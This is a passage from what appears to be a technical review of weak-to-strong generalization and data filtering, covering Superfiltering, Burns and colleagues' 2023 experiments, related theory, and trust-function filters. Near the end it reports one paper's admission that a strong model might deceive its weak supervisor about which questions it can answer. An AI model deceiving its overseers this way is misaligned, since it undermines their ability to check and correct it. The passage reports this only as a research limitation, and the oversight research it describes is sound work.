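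GTR-base gives more direct evidence because it has only about a sixtieth of the target's parameters. In the 326,000-example experiment by Ivison and colleagues, its selections scored half a point higher on average than balanced random selection. But they did worse on four of the seven tests, and most of their advantage came from GSM8K, where they scored 32.8 and the random sample scored 21.8. Worked mathematics problems are fairly easy for an embedding model to find because they look so different from the rest of the pool. The SmolLM filters, which matched or beat random selection on five tasks, remain the best evidence for very small models that compute gradients.

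The self-filtering results are still relevant to a weak filter that imitates the target's ranking. If Llama 2 7B's own IFD scores pick worse data from a mixed pool than random selection does, a small model that reproduces those scores should do the same. Differences between its scores and the larger model's might help, but mainly by making the selection more random.

However, the results don't apply to every weak filter. Neither large comparison included the learning percentage or S2L, which both spread their selections across clusters. S2L beat random selection on a pool of mathematics data, using a filter model 39 times smaller than the target model.

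### Response length

Keeping the longest responses is another baseline that needs no filter model. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. With GPT-4 as judge, this model won 46.3% of comparisons against a model trained on *LIMA*'s 1,000 hand-picked examples and lost 28.3%. It also beat models trained on all of Alpaca or on the 1,000 examples that ChatGPT graded highest. ChatGPT had given most of the longest examples only 3.5 out of 5, so the *AlpaGasus* threshold of 4.5 would have removed them.

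Language models that act as judges tend to prefer longer responses, which could explain such a result. To test this, Zhao and colleagues prevented the model trained on all of Alpaca and the model trained on the top-graded examples from ending a response before 150 tokens, which made the response lengths similar. GPT-4 and a second judge, PaLM-2, still preferred the model trained on long responses. Human evaluators, told to ignore length, also preferred it to the full-data model in 71% of 425 comparisons, so length bias in the judges is not the whole explanation.

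The advantage was less clear on other measures. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades single responses from 1 to 10, Llama-2-7B scored nearly the same when trained on the longest examples (3.96) as on *LIMA* (3.95). Mistral-7B scored 5.80 with the longest examples, 6.18 with *LIMA* and 6.06 with the top-graded examples. These comparisons don't include 1,000 random examples, so they show that selecting by length is competitive with other selection methods, but not how much better it is than random selection.

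Xia and colleagues compared data selection with random sampling on benchmarks that need no AI judge. They grouped each data pool into clusters and selected examples by token length within each cluster. Llama3-8B trained on the selected data averaged 56.23 for OpenHermes2.5 and 55.51 for WildChat, higher than with any random sample or any of the six other methods. Qwen2-7B averaged 58.20 and 58.58, no better than with random selection. The researchers suggest that weaker base models benefit more from long texts.

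A weak filter that prefers long responses has to outperform selecting by length as well as selecting at random. The random baseline should arguably contain the same number of tokens, not just the same number of examples, because some of the filter's gain may come from training on more text.

### Chance and easy pools

The five random samples also show how much results can vary by chance. After training on random samples from WildChat, Llama3-8B scored from 43.90 to 51.92 on HumanEval, the programming test, and from 52.62 to 60.27 on GSM8K. A researcher who trained one model on selected data and one on random data could therefore report a gain of several points on a single test even if the selection method had no effect. Average scores varied less, differing by up to 2.4 points between random samples.

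Ivison and colleagues averaged three runs for the random baselines but trained only once for each selection method, so one unusual score can distort a comparison between methods. For example, when two embedding models each selected 10,000 examples from the large pool, GTR-base averaged almost five points higher than NV-Embed-v2. Almost all of that gap came from AlpacaEval, where they scored 43.8 and 10.9. Over the other six tests, their averages were 46.9 and 46.7. With the smaller pool, NV-Embed-v2 had the higher AlpacaEval score.

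A filter can look good on a pool with many poor responses, such as Alpaca, because even a crude rule removes some of them. Filtering with GPT-2 produced smaller gains on Alpaca-GPT4. The length rule also helped less on Evol-Instruct, which Zhao and colleagues consider better than Alpaca. There, models trained on the 1,000 longest examples did only slightly better in head-to-head comparisons than models trained on the 1,000 top-graded ones, and slightly worse on AlpacaEval 2.0 (4.09% against 4.32%).

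### The case for targeted selection

Supporters of selection can reply that a broad average is the wrong test. A random sample from a large, varied pool already covers most general skills, so a filter has little to add, but few of the sampled examples will be relevant to any one narrow task. The GSM8K results fit this argument. When Ivison and colleagues selected 10,000 examples for that test from the large pool, RDS+ scored 33.9 and random selection scored 17.4. On MMLU, which covers many subjects, RDS+ scored 47.5 and random selection scored 46.9.

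The advantage at small budgets also fits how some methods work. When developing SPICE, Chang and colleagues found that the information gained from each new example halved within 10 to 30 steps, so they included an option to stop once a new example adds less than a set fraction of what the first one added. If most of the benefit comes early, a comparison at 10,000 examples will understate it.

This defence applies to only some of the claims researchers have made for weak filters. It supports targeted methods like LESS and RDS+ when they have good sample questions, the task is narrow, and the pool contains relevant examples. It gives little support to scores like IFD, which rank a pool without reference to any task. A small budget also makes scoring a larger share of the total compute, so the defence is strongest for filters that are both targeted and small, such as GTR-base or the SmolLM models.

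Selection may help more with reasoning data, because problems differ widely in difficulty and solutions can be very long. *s1* and Gao and colleagues both report selections that beat random ones, but each filter included a model at least as large as the target model, so neither result shows that a weak filter would do as well.

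## How does choosing data differ from supplying the answers?

In the experiments so far, the weak model mostly chose among answers that people or other models had written. It can also write the answers itself, and a stronger model trained on them sometimes outperforms the weak model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) named this effect.

Developers steer chatbots partly by having people rate responses, which works only while people can tell good responses from bad ones. Nobody could reliably check a million lines of complicated code from a system more capable than its supervisors. Researchers at OpenAI wanted to study this problem, not save computation. Using models available in 2023, they had a weak model take the place of the human supervisor and a strong model take the place of the future system.

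### The experiment of 2023

The experiment has three training runs. First, a small pretrained model trains on correct labels for a task and becomes the weak teacher, which then labels new examples. A larger pretrained model, the student, trains on these weak labels. Finally, another copy of the larger model trains on correct labels, to show how well it can do with good data. The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three:

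$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{copy trained on correct labels}-\text{teacher}}$$

Suppose the teacher answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 80%, and the copy trained on correct labels 90%. The student has gained 20 of a possible 30 points, so its PGR is two thirds. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. Because PGR measures the fraction of the gap recovered, it can be just as high when the gain is small. If the teacher scored 86%, the student 88%, and the copy 89%, PGR would still be two thirds, although the student gained only two points.

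Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct, students typically recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the teacher was far smaller, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest teachers but sometimes over 40% from teachers closer to their own size. Results were worst for reward modelling, where students predicted which of two chatbot responses people prefer and usually recovered about 10%.

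Changing the training helped on some tasks, but no method worked on all of them. For the language tasks, the researchers replaced each weak label with a mixture of the label and the student's own prediction, rounded to yes or no. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student's prediction rounds to "yes", and that prediction has a weight of 0.75, the new target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. In chess, training a chain of models helped, with each model slightly larger than the one that labelled its data.

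The pattern of the teacher's errors mattered as well as their number. When the researchers replaced a teacher's errors with the same number of random ones, the student could become much more accurate than its labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn. In another test, they wrote the teacher's label into each question so that the student could copy it, and the share recovered with ordinary training fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

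Burns and colleagues give two reasons their results may be too optimistic about human supervision. Language models train on huge amounts of human text, so a future system may find human errors easier to imitate than today's models find those of a smaller model. Their students had also probably seen similar tasks solved in their pretraining text. An image experiment partly answers the second concern, because the student was pretrained without labels. It still reached 64.2% accuracy with a teacher that was 56.6% accurate, recovering 41.5% of the gap.

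Later work explained some of these results and found tasks where the effect does not occur. In the original experiments, the student chose between two labels or predicted a single chess move, whereas instruction tuning needs whole responses. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo gained no mathematical ability from training on weaker models' solutions to GSM8K problems (*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, 2025).

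### Three ways to use a weak model

A weak model can select data, write it, or write data that a filter then reduces. The arrangements differ in where correct information comes from and in how much damage a mistake does:

| Arrangement | Where correct information enters | What a mistake does |
|---|---|---|
| A weak model selects among a stronger source's answers | In the answers themselves | Spends part of the budget on a less useful example, or drops a useful one |
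| A weak teacher writes every answer | In the teacher's correct answers and the student's pretraining | Trains the student towards a wrong answer |
| A weak teacher writes the answers and a filter keeps some | In the same two places, plus any evidence the filter has about correctness | Lets a wrong answer through, or discards a correct one |

Suppose a strong source answers 95% of 10,000 questions correctly and a weak teacher answers 60%. Even a filter that picks 1,000 answers at random would keep about 950 correct ones from the strong source, compared with about 600 from the weak teacher.

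A better filter might accept 90% of the teacher's correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. It would keep 5,400 correct answers and 800 wrong ones, raising the share of correct answers from 60% to 87%. That is still worse than choosing at random from the strong source. To separate answers this well, the filter needs some evidence of which ones are correct, such as trust scores.

In *Superfiltering*, GPT-2 selected data using IFD scores, which don't measure whether an answer is correct. Selecting from Alpaca-GPT4 didn't require a correctness check, because GPT-4 had already written every answer. Although the paper's subtitle calls the method "weak-to-strong data filtering", GPT-2's success therefore doesn't show that weak supervisors can judge work beyond their ability.

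To test that claim, researchers would need to take questions the weak model can't answer, collect a mix of correct and incorrect answers from a stronger source, and count how often the filter kept the correct ones. Reward modelling in the 2023 experiments comes closer, because the small model had to judge responses that people or stronger models may have written. It was also the task on which students recovered least.

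### Wrong labels with correct neighbours

A student that fitted its teacher's labels perfectly would repeat every mistake in them, so a theory of weak-to-strong generalization has to explain why students avoid some of those mistakes. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) bases its explanation on similarities between examples. The teacher is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", labels it negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. The student is a simple classifier that uses a pretrained model's numerical representation of each review.

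The rule would label "an incredible waste of two hours" as positive. But it correctly labels "a horrible waste of two hours" as negative, and the student probably represents the two phrases similarly. Suppose a mislabelled review has nine similar reviews with correct labels, and the student gives all ten the same label. If it calls them positive, it matches one training label and misses nine. Training therefore favours calling them all negative, which corrects the teacher's mistake. The same reasoning explains how the student can classify reviews that contain neither "incredible" nor "horrible", an effect called coverage expansion.

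The theory makes three main assumptions. Examples with wrong labels or none must have many correctly labelled neighbours, the student must usually treat neighbours alike, and the teacher must be right more than half the time within each class. For a student that always treats neighbours alike, and under some further technical conditions, the bound for one class is

$$\text{true error}\le\text{disagreement with the teacher}+\alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

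Here α is the teacher's error rate, and c measures how well correctly and wrongly labelled examples are connected. If c is 0.8, any sufficiently large group containing half of the correctly labelled examples has neighbours among at least 40% of the wrongly labelled ones. The theorem requires this only for groups that the student could produce. If the teacher is wrong 20% of the time and the student's answers differ from the teacher's 20% of the time, the bound is 0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.2) = 0.16, so the student must be more accurate than its teacher.

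On real film reviews, the rule mislabelled 11% of the negative reviews it covered, while the student's error was at most 4% in five training runs. On positive reviews, the rule's error was 33%, and the student's reached 35%. The estimate of c was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones, so the theory correctly predicted where the student would improve. On reviews without a label, the student's highest error rates were 16% and 29%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The test used one dataset and a very simple teacher, and the researchers could only approximate c because finding the worst-connected group exactly takes too much computation.

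A teacher that gives no label when it is unsure works much like a filter. The theory implies that discarding uncertain answers does little harm if the remaining data includes correct answers to closely similar questions. A filter that removed every example from a region of the pool would leave the student with nothing there to generalize from. The theory also suggests that an isolated wrong answer among correct neighbours is fairly harmless, but that the student will learn the error if the teacher gets most of a group of similar questions wrong.

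### Gain from disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the student's improvement to its misfit, the error that remains between the trained student and its teacher's labels. They prove that

$$\text{student's error}\le\text{teacher's error}-\text{misfit}$$

Suppose the correct outputs for two inputs are both 0, and the teacher gives 3 and 4. The student can produce any output for the first input, but its representation of the second allows only 0, so the closest it can come to the teacher is 3 and 0. The teacher's total squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. The misfit, which is the squared difference between the student and the teacher, is 16, and this leaves the student with an error of 9. The student does better than the teacher because it can't reproduce the teacher's mistake on the second input.

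The proof covers tasks with numerical outputs and squared error. It assumes that the student can represent the correct function and finds the best possible fit to the teacher. It also assumes that averaging any two functions the student can learn gives another function it can learn. This holds when only the last linear layer of a network is trained, but generally not when the whole network is. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification. It also avoids the averaging assumption by letting the student combine several strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as the number of models grows.

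Charikar and colleagues tested the relationship on predicting properties of molecules, such as solubility, and found that the gain closely followed the misfit. They also used it to choose between weak teachers, picking the one whose error minus the misfit was smallest. On one dataset with eight teachers, this rule picked the teacher with the best student. But that student's error was 1.07, above the 0.90 that the inequality allows, and the other seven students exceeded their limits too. The assumptions therefore held only approximately, and a second version of the theorem accounts for this with extra error terms. The rule also requires each teacher's true error, so someone has to supply some correct answers.

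A student's disagreement with its teacher is a good sign only when the student is the better model. When the researchers swapped their weak and strong models, the amount of disagreement matched the amount of accuracy lost. A larger network can be the weaker model. With very little pretraining data, a two-layer network learned a better representation than an eight-layer one.

A filter is most useful for removing wrong answers that the student would otherwise learn, and disagreement between student and teacher after training doesn't reveal those. In the example with two inputs, they disagree on the 4, but removing it would still leave the student with 3 and 0, because that label had no effect on what the student learned. The harmful label is the 3, which the student fitted perfectly. This agrees with the 2023 finding that students improve least when the teacher's errors are easy to imitate.

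The theorem also averages errors over one distribution of inputs, so if a filter keeps only some kinds of questions, the guarantee covers only those kinds.

### Easy examples that contain something harder

Neither theory explains how a student could learn something that its teacher can't detect. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) offers a mechanism, using artificial data in which each example contains an easy feature, a hard feature or both, along with noise. In a picture of a dog, the face might be the easy feature and the tail the hard one. The teacher is a linear network that learns only faces, so it labels pictures with a face correctly and guesses when there is only a tail.

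When a picture shows both a face and a tail, the teacher labels it correctly because of the face. The student, a two-layer network, can use those labels to learn what tails look like. It can then classify pictures that show only a tail, which the teacher can't.

In a simulation, 40% of the examples had only the easy feature, 30% had both and 30% had only the hard one. The teacher should be right on the 70% with the easy feature and on half of the rest, or 85% overall, and its measured accuracy was 85.1%. With 75 weakly labelled examples, the student memorized noise and did about as well as the teacher. With 2,000 it surpassed the teacher. With 20,000 it became almost perfect early in training, then got worse as it began to fit the wrong labels. Oh and colleagues prove these results about the student for their artificial data, except for the late decline.

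The pattern was similar but much weaker with handwritten digits, some of them dimmed to make them hard to read. The student was 1.4 points worse than the teacher with 500 examples, 2.4 points better with 1,000 and 0.7 points better with 2,500. Students' scores varied by one to four points between runs, so the rise and fall could be due to chance.

The mechanism requires enough examples with both features and a teacher that labels them reliably. A high share of correct answers is therefore not enough. From 10,000 examples in the simulation's proportions, a filter could keep the 4,000 that have only the easy feature. Every label would be correct, but the student would get no examples of the hard feature. The 3,000 examples with both features are labelled just as well and are far more useful. Oh and colleagues suggest developing selection methods that favour such examples, though they don't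 test one. The teacher's confidence would be a poor guide. In their data, the teacher responds mainly to the easy feature, so its confidence would be about the same whether or not an example also has the hard one.

This may explain why a simple filter did little in the 2023 experiments. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the teacher was most confident. The filter helped when about 60% of the weak labels were correct but stopped helping at 70% to 80%, even though the teacher's confidence was usually a good estimate of its accuracy. The filter may have kept examples that were too easy, but it also discarded most of the data, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

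Another of their experiments isolates the effect of easy examples by using correct labels throughout. They trained models on chess puzzles that people find easy. The models improved on the test set as a whole, but on hard puzzles they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well, so how much keeping only easy examples hurts performance depends on the task.

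### What weak answers can't supply

Outperforming a weak teacher is a lower standard than matching a model trained on correct answers. In the example with two inputs, the student beats its teacher but keeps an error of 9 however much data it gets. To study this remaining error, Somerstep and colleagues treat a pretrained model as a mixture of ways of answering, which they call latent concepts. They assume that ideal further training would change only how often the model uses each one.

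Suppose a strong model answers curtly 80% of the time and politely 20%, and its developers want it to always be polite. They have a weak teacher that is always polite but often wrong. If the strong model trains on the teacher's answers, it learns both the politeness and the mistakes. The developers can instead put some of the teacher's answers in the strong model's prompt and ask it to write new ones, a method called label refinement. The strong model then avoids many of the mistakes but may still sometimes be curt, because the examples don't completely rule out the unwanted style. Somerstep and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, neither method generally produces the ideal model, even with unlimited data.

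One procedure identifies the different ways of answering in the strong model's own output, then uses the weak teacher's answers only to recognize the desired one. This works if the ways of answering are clearly distinguishable, if each of the teacher's ways of answering resembles the strong model's version of it more than any other, and if the strong model already answers well when it uses the right one.

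A simple version of this approach used GPT-4o-mini as the strong model and four smaller models as teachers to give GPT-4o-mini a particular persona. It grouped GPT-4o-mini's own answers into clusters, found the cluster most similar to the teachers' answers, and trained GPT-4o-mini on that cluster. This transferred the persona and kept the model's accuracy. Training directly on the teachers' answers made the model less accurate, while refinement kept its accuracy but transferred the persona only partly.

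The method keeps the strong model's own answers and uses the weak teacher's answers only to decide which ones to keep. It is therefore again a way of choosing data, with correct information coming from the stronger source. But a mistake does more harm than when GPT-2 ranks single examples, because matching the wrong cluster would train the model on the wrong behaviour throughout. Filtering the weak answers themselves wouldn't solve the original problem if they all shared a flaw, since every subset would contain it.

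Selecting from the strong model's output is harder when good and bad answers look alike. A subtly wrong proof can look almost the same as a correct one, whereas a curt answer is easy to tell from a polite one. Somerstep and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

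## Can weak answers be filtered until they train as well as correct ones?

A weak teacher model writes wrong answers as fluently as correct ones, so a filter needs evidence other than fluency to tell them apart.

### Confidence and agreement

The simplest filter uses the teacher's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its own answer, averaged over the tokens so that long answers aren't penalized. Developers keep the answers with the highest confidence. This works only if the teacher tends to be unsure when it is wrong. In a variant, the teacher states how confident it is, but when Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose chess moves this way from a Qwen3-0.6B teacher, four of the five students did worse than students trained on randomly chosen moves.

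Another filter keeps only the answers on which two teachers agree. Suppose each teacher answers 60% of four-option questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated and evenly spread over the wrong options. Both are right on 36% of questions, and they give the same wrong answer on about 5%. Keeping the 41% on which they agree raises the share of correct answers from 60% to 87%. But if the teachers make identical mistakes, they agree on everything and the share stays at 60%. Models that learned from similar text probably fall between these extremes.

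Filtering weak answers by confidence or by agreement between two teachers helped little in the main multiple-choice experiment in *Trust Functions*. The teacher, OLMo2-1B, answered questions from five benchmarks, and the student, OLMo2-13B, trained on a selection of those answers. The student averaged 74.7% with randomly chosen answers, 75.1% with the most confident ones and 76.7% with those on which two teachers agreed. Measuring confidence with five solved examples in the teacher's prompt raised the average to 77.9%, still below the 81.2% from training on correct labels.

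### Predicting mistakes from the teacher's activations

Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried to get more information out of the teacher. When a model writes the last token of its answer, its final layer holds a list of numbers that depends on the question and everything written so far. This list, which has 1,024 entries for Qwen3-0.6B, is the input to the small network that produces the trust score.

To train this network, the researchers have the teacher answer questions with known answers and mark each response right or wrong. They then use the network to score the teacher's responses to new questions and keep the highest-scoring ones. This adds little computation because the teacher already produces the activations when it answers.

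A common measure of such a filter is AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In a test on chess puzzles, the AUC was 0.96 with activations from the end of the answer and 0.74 with those from the end of the question. The question alone thus gives some indication of whether the teacher will get it right, but much of the evidence appears only after the teacher has chosen a move.

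### How close filtered answers come

The table shows some of the results, as percentages of test questions answered correctly. "Unfiltered" means a random sample of the teacher's answers. Within each row, the student trained on the same number of examples in every condition.

| Test | Teacher (score) | Student | Untrained | Unfiltered | Filtered | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | OLMo2-1B (43.1) | OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
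| Multiple choice | Qwen3-0.6B (52.6) | Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| AIME mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B (4.3) | Qwen3-4B | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| AIME mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B (4.3) | Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| MATH-500 | Gemma3-1B (43.5) | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.8 | 43.0 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-1B (28.5) | OLMo2-13B | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B (6.9) | Qwen3-14B | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

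On multiple-choice questions, filtered answers trained student models about as well as true labels did. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found no significant difference for five of the eight students they tested. Filtered answers did significantly better for one, and true labels for two, including OLMo2-13B. However, they tested each difference only in the direction the results already favoured, at the 5% level, so two equally good models would show a "significant" difference about 10% of the time. Under the usual two-sided test, none of the eight differences would be significant. Any gap is small, though these results don't prove that the two kinds of label are equally good.

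The size of the benefit depends heavily on the benchmark. OLMo2-13B gained 6.2 points on average from filtering, and almost five of those came from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. Training on the unfiltered answers lowered the model's OpenBookQA score from 65.4 to 54.2, while training on the filtered ones raised it to 78.8.

The trust function's training data are another reason for caution. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report training it on about 100,000 examples from MMLU. That size matches the auxiliary training set distributed with MMLU, which borrows questions from other benchmarks, including OpenBookQA and ARC, a collection of school science questions. If they used that set, the trust function had probably already been trained on many of the questions it later filtered, with answers marked right or wrong. With Qwen3-0.6B as the teacher, the AUC was at least 0.997 on OpenBookQA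 and both parts of ARC, but 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA, the other two benchmarks.

Even so, the main finding holds when only SciQ and SocialIQA are counted. Averaged over both benchmarks and all eight students, the scores are 73.6 for unfiltered answers, 74.8 for filtered ones and 74.9 for true labels. Filtering closed nearly all of the gap between unfiltered answers and true labels, but the gap was only 1.3 points.

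In mathematics, the students trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for matching the teacher's answers. The Qwen3 results are hard to interpret because students got most of the improvement even from the unfiltered answers of a teacher that solves 4% of AIME problems. Other researchers have found that Qwen models can improve even when their rewards are wrong, which may also explain why the filter did well with a purity of only 0.69. The MATH-500 result for Llama-3.1-8B is more convincing, since Llama models are less prone to this effect. Training on 500 unfiltered answers made the model worse, while training on 500 filtered ones brought it within a point of its score with true labels.

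A large reward model could also filter the answers. Qwen3-4B scored 23.3 on AIME after training on answers selected by Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained to grade mathematics, compared with 22.0 after training on answers selected by the trust function. The trust function is much smaller, but it needs labelled answers from each new teacher.

### A different starting point from performance gap recovered

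*Trust Functions* reports its results as "recovery", which resembles the performance gap recovered (PGR) of Burns and colleagues but starts from the untrained student instead of the weak teacher:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{student on weak labels}-\text{untrained student}}{\text{student on true labels}-\text{untrained student}}$$

For OLMo2-13B on multiple choice, training on filtered answers recovers 7.1 of 7.4 points, or 96%, while training on unfiltered answers recovers 12%. PGR, which is measured from the teacher's score of 43.1, would be 99% and 83%, respectively. Recovery is the stricter measure here because the student would already have a PGR of 81% without training, which accounts for most of the 83% for unfiltered answers.

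In chess, recovery is higher than PGR. The untrained models score zero, partly because they often fail to write a valid move, so recovery includes the gain from learning the format. OLMo2-13B's score of 41.5 after training on filtered answers is a recovery of 76% but a PGR of only 50%. Learning the format may also explain how Qwen3-14B reached 38.1 after training on randomly selected answers from a teacher that solves 6.9% of puzzles.

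The OLMo2 chess result is also the clearest case in which mostly correct labels weren't enough. About 93% of the teacher's moves that passed the filter were correct, yet the student scored 13 points lower than the one trained on true labels. The filter may have left out the harder puzzles that would teach a stronger student the most.

### Why filtered labels sometimes beat true ones

With Qwen3 models, students trained on filtered moves often played chess better than students trained on true labels. The true-label students trained on an ordinary sample of puzzles, so the two groups differed in both puzzles and moves. Two control experiments help separate these effects. One used random puzzles with the same spread of difficulty as the trusted ones and kept the teacher's moves. The other kept the trusted puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the ones the dataset lists as correct.

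| Puzzles | Moves | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Teacher's | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Random, matched for difficulty | Teacher's | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| Trusted | Teacher's | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Trusted | Correct | 24.8 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 43.6 |
| Random | Correct | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |

The trusted puzzles are easier than average, but that doesn't fully explain the benefit of filtering. Matching their difficulty gave Qwen3-1.7B most of the benefit and Qwen3-4B about a third of it, while it made the two larger students worse.

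Relabelling changed only 4.7% of the moves, because the rest were already correct, and it lowered all four scores slightly. Some of the teacher's "wrong" moves were evidently good. Stockfish, a chess engine, rated many of them above the move in the dataset, and 66.1% led to a winning mate. If a dataset lists only one correct move when several win, the other winning moves are counted as mistakes.

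For Qwen3-14B, the choice of puzzles mattered more than the moves. With correct moves in both cases, it scored 43.6 when trained on trusted puzzles and 39.9 when trained on random ones. But the two middle-sized students did slightly better when trained on the random puzzles. Training students on correct moves for random puzzles as difficult as the trusted ones would show whether the trusted puzzles have any advantage besides being easy.

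Differences of a point or two are also weak evidence. Qwen3-4B scored 38.7 after training on 25,000 correctly labelled puzzles and 36.3 after training on 50,000, which suggests scores vary by at least that much for reasons unrelated to the filter.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also found that the trusted examples have more similar gradients, so they push the student in more consistent directions. The researchers suggest this makes training more stable. The similarity could equally be a by-product of choosing easy puzzles that resemble one another. For other kinds of data, selection methods such as SPICE are designed to select examples with varied gradients.

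### A chain of teachers

A student that outperforms its teacher can then teach a larger model. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried this in chess, starting from Qwen3-0.6B and moving up through the family to Qwen3-14B, with a new trust function at each step. Qwen3-14B solved 48.2% of the puzzles when trained this way, compared with 44.1% when trained directly on filtered moves from Qwen3-0.6B and 46.1% when trained on filtered moves from Qwen3-8B.

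Most of this gain comes from the filter. A chain without filtering reached 39.1%, only one point higher than training directly on the smallest teacher's unfiltered moves.

The chain doesn't reduce the need for correct answers, though, because each trust function trains on labelled puzzles. In a separate test, the AUC was 0.76 with 100 labelled puzzles, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. Each true-label student also trained on 50,000, so a developer with that many could train on them directly. The chess experiments therefore show how filtering behaves when labels are plentiful and nobody would need it.

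### Deciding how many answers to keep

In the multiple-choice experiments, the researchers used the true labels to count the teacher's correct answers, then kept that many answers, up to 2,000. They didn't use the labels to choose individual answers, but a developer without labels wouldn't know how many to keep. The paper therefore offers a way to set a threshold using a calibration set, a small labelled sample of the new data.

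Suppose n calibration answers score above a threshold and a share r of them are wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate above that threshold is no more than

$$U=r+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 answers, 6% of them wrong, and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the second term is √(3.00/2,000), or 0.039, so the bound is about 9.9%. A developer who can accept 10% wrong labels could use this threshold if the calibration set resembles the rest of the data.

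That guarantee holds for a threshold fixed in advance. If someone tries many thresholds and picks one that passes, it may have passed by chance. A standard correction divides δ by the number of thresholds tried. With 100 thresholds, the bound in the example rises to 12.2%, which no longer meets the target.

In the paper's own test, which used 3,000 calibration puzzles and 3,000 candidate thresholds, the lowest corrected bound was 15.1%, above the 10% target. The paper therefore reports the uncorrected version, which kept 16.1% of the remaining puzzles. The error rate among those it kept was below 10%. Testing fewer thresholds, or choosing the threshold on half of the calibration set and computing the bound on the other half, would give a firmer guarantee.

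The bound limits how many errors get through, but not whether they follow a pattern that the student can learn.

### Using the strong model's own answers

A filter discards the questions on which the weak teacher is unreliable, but the strong model may already know some of those answers. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train the strong model to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. They use questions with known correct answers, from ARC in the main experiments, and record which ones the model gets right. On new questions, the model trains on its own answer if the predicted probability that it knows the answer is above 0.8, and on the weak teacher's label otherwise.

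They also adjust the teacher's labels towards those of similar questions. The new label is 90% the original and 10% a weighted average of its neighbours' labels. If the teacher gives "correct" a probability of 0.45 and the neighbours average 0.95, the new label is 0.405 + 0.095 = 0.5. This smoothing can therefore flip a label only when the teacher's probability is close to 0.5, so confident mistakes remain.

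The experiments turned three benchmarks into yes-or-no questions about whether a proposed answer is right. With Qwen-1.8B as the teacher and Qwen-14B as the student, the accuracies were:

| Model and training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 83.8 | 78.9 | 79.1 |
| Student, all weak labels | 88.1 | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| Student, all weak labels, plus correct ARC answers as a second task | 90.0 | 82.6 | 82.3 |
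| Student, selective method | 90.6 | 83.4 | 83.9 |
| Student, true labels | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

The selective method beat ordinary weak-label training on all three tests, but some of the gain came from the correct ARC answers rather than from choosing between labels. Adding those answers as a second task gave about three-quarters of the improvement on SciQ, two-thirds on BoolQ and a little over a third on CosmosQA. On BoolQ, a method that only changes the loss function came within 0.1 points of the selective one.

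The method still leaves a larger gap to training on true labels than trust filtering did on multiple choice, though the two papers use different models and tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable. The selective method also lets a confidently wrong student train on its own mistake, which the teacher can't correct. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that a strong model might deceive its weak supervisor, in which case its judgement of which questions it can answer correctly would be least reliable in the most important cases.

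### What these filters need

Trust functions and predictors of what a model knows are both trained on labelled data, and how well they work on new data depends on how similar the tasks are. A trust function trained on chess had an AUC of 0.556 on multiple-choice questions, barely better than guessing. Lang and colleagues' predictor, trained on ARC, had an AUC of 0.89 on SciQ, which also has science questions. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, its AUC was 0.48, no better than guessing. Training the predictor on GSM8K itself raised that only to 0.69.

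Both methods also need answers that someone can mark as right or wrong, at least in the labelled data, such as multiple-choice options, chess moves and final results in mathematics. For most instruction-tuning requests, someone would have to define an acceptable response before a trust score could be computed. Even in mathematics, the score covers only the final answer, so a student model could still learn from faulty reasoning that reaches the correct result.

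### Training a better filter on weak labels

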